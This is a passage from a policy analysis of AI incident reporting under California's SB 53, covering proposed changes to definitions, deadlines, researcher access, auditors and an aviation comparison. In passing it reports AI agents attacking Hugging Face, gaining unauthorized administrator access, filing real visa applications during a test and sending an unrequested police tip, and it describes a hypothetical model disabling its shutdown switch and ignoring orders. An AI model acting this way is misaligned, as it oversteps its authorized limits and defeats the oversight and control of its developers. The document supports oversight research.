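| Discovery by outsiders | Agents' posts on a German wiki | More than three months | The agents' public posts, but not their instructions | The researchers, within what the agents left in public |
| Investigation by invitation | METR and Redwood Research | 44 days after the attack ended | Very high on agents' behavior; nothing on the company's response | The company and the investigators, with dates set by the company |
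| Lawsuit | California's complaint, 16 November | About four months | An alleged total of more than 80 losses of control, with few details of most | The Attorney General, limited by what the company handed over |
| Employee reports | None published so far | Annual report from 2027 | Anonymized totals | The employee, then the Attorney General |
| New York filings | None in 2026 | Annual report after the law takes effect in 2027 | Probably little about individual incidents | State law |
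| Illinois filings | None published so far | Unknown | Probably little about individual incidents | State law |
| EU filings | None published so far | No fixed date for the public | Possibly dates and categories, on request | The European Commission |

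## Changes that would make the reports usable

Governor Newsom began the process of revising SB 53 on 18 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its best-known proposal would let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, but the agency also wants companies to report more incidents and report them sooner.

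Changes that give Cal OES more information would help outside researchers only if some of it reached them. A broader definition of an incident, for example, would bring Cal OES more reports, but the public would still get one anonymized summary a year.

### A broader definition of an incident

The order directed the agency to consider requiring companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. SB 53 currently covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The order did not specify how serious a loss of control would have to be before companies had to report it, and it did not mention the theft of model weights, which companies must report only if someone gets hurt.

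Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. But they think "loss of control" and "deception" are too hard to prove for a reporting duty to depend on them. They would instead base the duty on which information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

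That is close to what a researcher would want to know, but it would make a poor legal test by itself because a company could always say an event had not surprised it. It works better as a guide for lawmakers choosing specific categories. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have narrow authority to revise those categories, partly because some kinds of events will become less informative once people understand them well.

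OpenAI has made a narrower request. In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Hugging Face's chief executive had called 18 days earlier for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents.

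OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely, but it leaves out cases where a model escapes control inside OpenAI's own network. The request was also mainly about monitoring, and a duty to monitor would help outsiders only if companies also had to report what they found.

The federal definition of a control incident is broader. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the limits the agent breaks can be implicit, so an action can count even if the company hadn't specifically forbidden it.

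One of Anthropic's cases shows how much the wording matters. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

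| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's definition | Federal control incident | Arnold and Llerena's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Disputable | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model files real visa applications during a test | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
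| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No | No | No | Yes |

California could cover all four events by combining the federal definition with a separate category for any theft of weights. It could also include near misses, as GovAI recommends. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

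The main drawback of a broader definition is the number of reports it would produce. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The cost to companies depends on what else the law requires. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specializes in AI control systems. Kimura argued that OpenAI's proposal would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

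This objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Writing a few paragraphs about a known incident takes little work. California could limit the monitoring duty to large developers and still require every frontier developer to report what it finds.

A new definition would also make the counts harder to compare over time. If Cal OES counted no incidents one year and 60 the next, many readers would assume AI had become much more dangerous. The office could avoid this by also publishing how many incidents met the old definition.

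### A quick notice and a full report

The November recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article. Faster reporting would give officials a chance to warn other companies while a danger continues.

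A shorter deadline would not help with incidents that a company is slow to discover. Hoefer reports that Anthropic's model sent a tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay therefore came before any reporting deadline would have started. A duty to monitor models, like the one OpenAI proposed, would do more to shorten that part of the delay.

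Two days is also too short for a careful explanation. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice followed by a thorough report, which would fit well with the new deadline. In the hypothetical laboratory accident, the company could send its three-sentence statement within 48 hours. The full report, perhaps two months later, would have to explain that the model had disabled the shutdown switch and ignored earlier orders. Most of what a researcher could learn from the accident would be in the second report.

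Requiring a full report for every minor event would be wasteful. Arnold and Llerena would require short reports for a wide range of events and more demanding reports for a narrower range of serious ones. They also suggest letting companies report some information periodically or in anonymized totals, so that companies aren't worse off for looking hard for problems.

#### Rules and investigations

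Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have both rulemaking authority and investigative powers. Rulemaking authority would let an agency decide in advance what a report must contain and update those requirements as the technology changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General limited rulemaking authority, over the definition of a large developer. The final law dropped that provision.

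Investigative powers would help answer questions that the designers of a reporting form did not anticipate. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes state laws for requiring companies to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

The legal power to demand information may not be enough by itself, as the Attorney General's dispute with OpenAI over its answers to his subpoenas suggests. An agency would learn more if the law listed the records every company must keep, such as agents' transcripts and the instructions they received, and gave the agency's staff the right to inspect them.

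Candid reports carry legal risk for companies. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection, or credit for good faith, to companies that disclose near misses.

That is a reasonable trade for near misses, because by definition they stopped short of a full incident. It would be harder to justify after an attack on another company, since the victim might lose a claim for damages. A narrower protection would keep plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave the reporting company liable for anything they could prove by other means.

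### Deciding which reports come first

More reports would be of little use if Cal OES could not read them properly. If five companies each sent 80 a year, the employees in the two positions that the Governor proposed for SB 53 would each have to review about four a week, on top of all their other duties under the act.

Ziosi and colleagues say that California's early choices about how to sort incident information, which companies to cover, and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks should be will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The two goals are linked because an official cannot rank a report that leaves out how the incident happened.

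Cal OES must review every developer's report, but it can choose the order and depth of its reviews. It could start with incidents where harm is continuing, then look at flaws that might affect other companies, and end with isolated problems that have been fully fixed.

That order makes sense for an emergency agency, but a long queue of unreviewed reports could distort the published figures by making the year look calmer than it was. Cal OES could solve this by publishing the number of reports still waiting. It could also give every report a quick first review and examine only a few in detail.

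An emergency agency also has different priorities from a researcher. Cal OES might treat a report as low priority if the model deceived its developer only once, did no damage and no longer runs, even if the case is of great scientific interest. An outside adviser could help the agency notice such cases.

### Letting more people see the reports

SB 53 already allows Cal OES to send incident reports to federal agencies. Arnold and Llerena want states to use such powers more and to extend them to information about internal use, because the federal government will usually take the lead on national security. They also favor sharing with close allies.

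*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York could share AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use to exchange confidential information. California would find it harder to join, because SB 53 mentions only "appropriate state agencies" and it is unclear whether this includes agencies in other states.

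Sharing among officials would help outside researchers indirectly at best. An agency with more specialists might spot that three companies had reported the same flaw and publish a warning. But each new recipient increases the chance of a leak, and a company that expects its report to be shared widely may write less.

#### Vetted researchers

A more direct approach would be to let approved researchers read the reports under strict conditions. No one seems to have publicly proposed this for SB 53. The European Union does something comparable with very large social media platforms and search engines, which must give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator.

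The Legislature would do better to require Cal OES to give access to researchers who meet set conditions than to merely allow it. A report would probably lose its exemption if Cal OES disclosed it voluntarily, but not if a law required the disclosure.

The conditions would have to cover conflicts of interest, since people in this small field often move between companies, government and research groups. They would also have to specify who can object to a publication. METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's limits on their questions and on what they could publish. A state program could let researchers choose their own questions and allow officials to remove only trade secrets, personal information and details that would help an attacker.

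Vetted access would give up some transparency, because most readers could not check the researchers' evidence. But several independent teams could examine the same reports and compare their conclusions. The cost to the state would be modest for a few dozen short reports, but considerable if researchers also needed secure access to millions of pages of agents' transcripts.

#### Independent verification organizations

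Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application process for the state-approved auditors that SB 813 provides for. Companies do not yet have to hire one. LaRoche notes that Illinois, by contrast, requires an annual independent audit.

The order included questions about whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their laboratories for periodic audits, and whether verifiers should check the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It included no question about whether verifiers should check incident reports. California's governor announced in November that the agency had recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

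It would be valuable for the verifiers to cover incident reports too. Someone with regular access to a company's logs could notice an event the company should have reported but didn't. If Cal OES then counted no incidents for a year, researchers could trust that figure much more. Arnold and Llerena make the related suggestion that outside auditors could gather the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

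The weakness is that a verifier needs the company's business. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reports. To address this, the November recommendations suggest that the state license verifiers, revoke the licenses of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider choosing each company's verifier. The public would still learn little unless the law also required verifiers to publish a summary of their findings.

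### Publishing sooner

Cal OES could release totals every three months instead of once a year. This would cost little and help researchers notice a sudden rise in incidents, but it would make anonymity harder to preserve under the current definition. If incidents averaged three a year, about five in six quarterly reports would contain one incident or none.

A broader definition would ease this problem. With 20 or 30 incidents in a quarter, Cal OES could break them down by type without revealing much about any one company, unless nearly all of them came from the same developer.

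Researchers could not learn what went wrong from totals alone, so Cal OES could also publish a short account of each serious incident once the company had fixed the underlying flaw. Software security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish the details of a flaw. A similar time limit would protect other companies while they updated their systems and would keep a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely.

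Arnold and Llerena, who want governments to be able to issue public warnings, do not propose a timetable. The last of the ten practices in the federal guidance is for developers themselves to share information publicly. If a company has already published a good account, Cal OES would only need to link to it and add anything important the company left out.

#### How aviation does it

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that the annex also requires countries to investigate near misses, without seeking to assign blame. Investigators are supposed to produce a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If they need longer, they must publish an interim statement on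 each anniversary of the accident.

On 10 January 2027, a serious air accident could happen in the United States and an AI company could discover a critical safety incident.

| | Air accident | AI incident under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Preliminary report by 9 February 2027, which US investigators normally publish | Confidential report to Cal OES by 25 January 2027 |
| Main public report | Final report by 10 January 2028, if possible | Annual report on 1 January 2028, at the earliest |
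| Content of the main public report | What happened, why, and how to prevent it | Anonymized totals |

The main public reports could come out nine days apart, but the aviation report would explain the accident, while the Cal OES report might only include the incident in a total. By then, the public would also have had a basic account of the air accident for 11 months.

Cal OES could aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days on each year's one or two worst incidents. California could not simply copy the US National Transportation Safety Board's system, because the board has about 400 employees and its investigators are independent of the airlines. A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows its model misbehaved.

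US aviation law also addresses companies' fear of lawsuits. It bars people from using the board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, although they can still use the facts that its investigators collected. California could publish its incident reports and, in exchange, give them similar protection.

### Would more reporting rules do more harm than good?

Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary on a federal proposal, that the United States needs a single law that overrides state ones because differing state rules are costly and confusing. California, New York and Illinois currently share one definition of a critical safety incident. If California changed its definition, a company might have to report an event in one state but not in the other two.

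This is a real drawback, but California could limit it by adopting the federal definition of a control incident, which companies may already be using. Waiting for a single national law could also take years, and meanwhile researchers would have little official evidence about what kind of law was needed.

John Bailey's AEI report is more favorable to what California has done. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reason to be cautious about the November proposals for state safety standards and limits on AI that designs its own successors, but a much weaker reason to oppose better incident reports, which would make a transparency-based approach work as intended.

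### What needs a new law

Cal OES could make some of these changes itself, but the most important ones need the Legislature.

| Change | Who has proposed it | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Report loss of control without injury | Newsom's order, as an option to study; Arnold and Llerena | Yes |
| Report within 48 hours | The November recommendations | Yes |
| Follow the first notice with a full report | Arnold and Llerena | Yes, to make it compulsory; Cal OES could ask for one now |
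| Give an agency rulemaking and investigative powers | Arnold and Llerena | Yes |
| Set an order of priority for reviews | Ziosi and colleagues raise the question | No |
| Send incident reports to federal agencies | Arnold and Llerena | No |
| Send internal-use summaries to federal agencies | Arnold and Llerena | Probably |
| Give vetted researchers access | No known proposal | Yes, for a secure program |
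| Have verifiers look for unreported incidents | No specific proposal | Yes, to make companies cooperate |
| Publish totals every three months | No known proposal | Probably not |
| Publish case reports after a fix | No specific proposal | Probably not if the company agrees; otherwise a new law would be safer |

In early December, the Legislature had no bill based on the November recommendations because legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. According to Lost Coast Outpost, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants faster action. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the group urged Newsom to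 call a special session or use his existing powers.

A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. The first annual report to cover a full year under the new rules would then be due on 1 January 2029. Lawmakers could make the changes take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house.

Congress could undo this work by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits. Its sponsor's summary lists SB 53 among the laws it would displace. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the override does not depend on the bill's new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.
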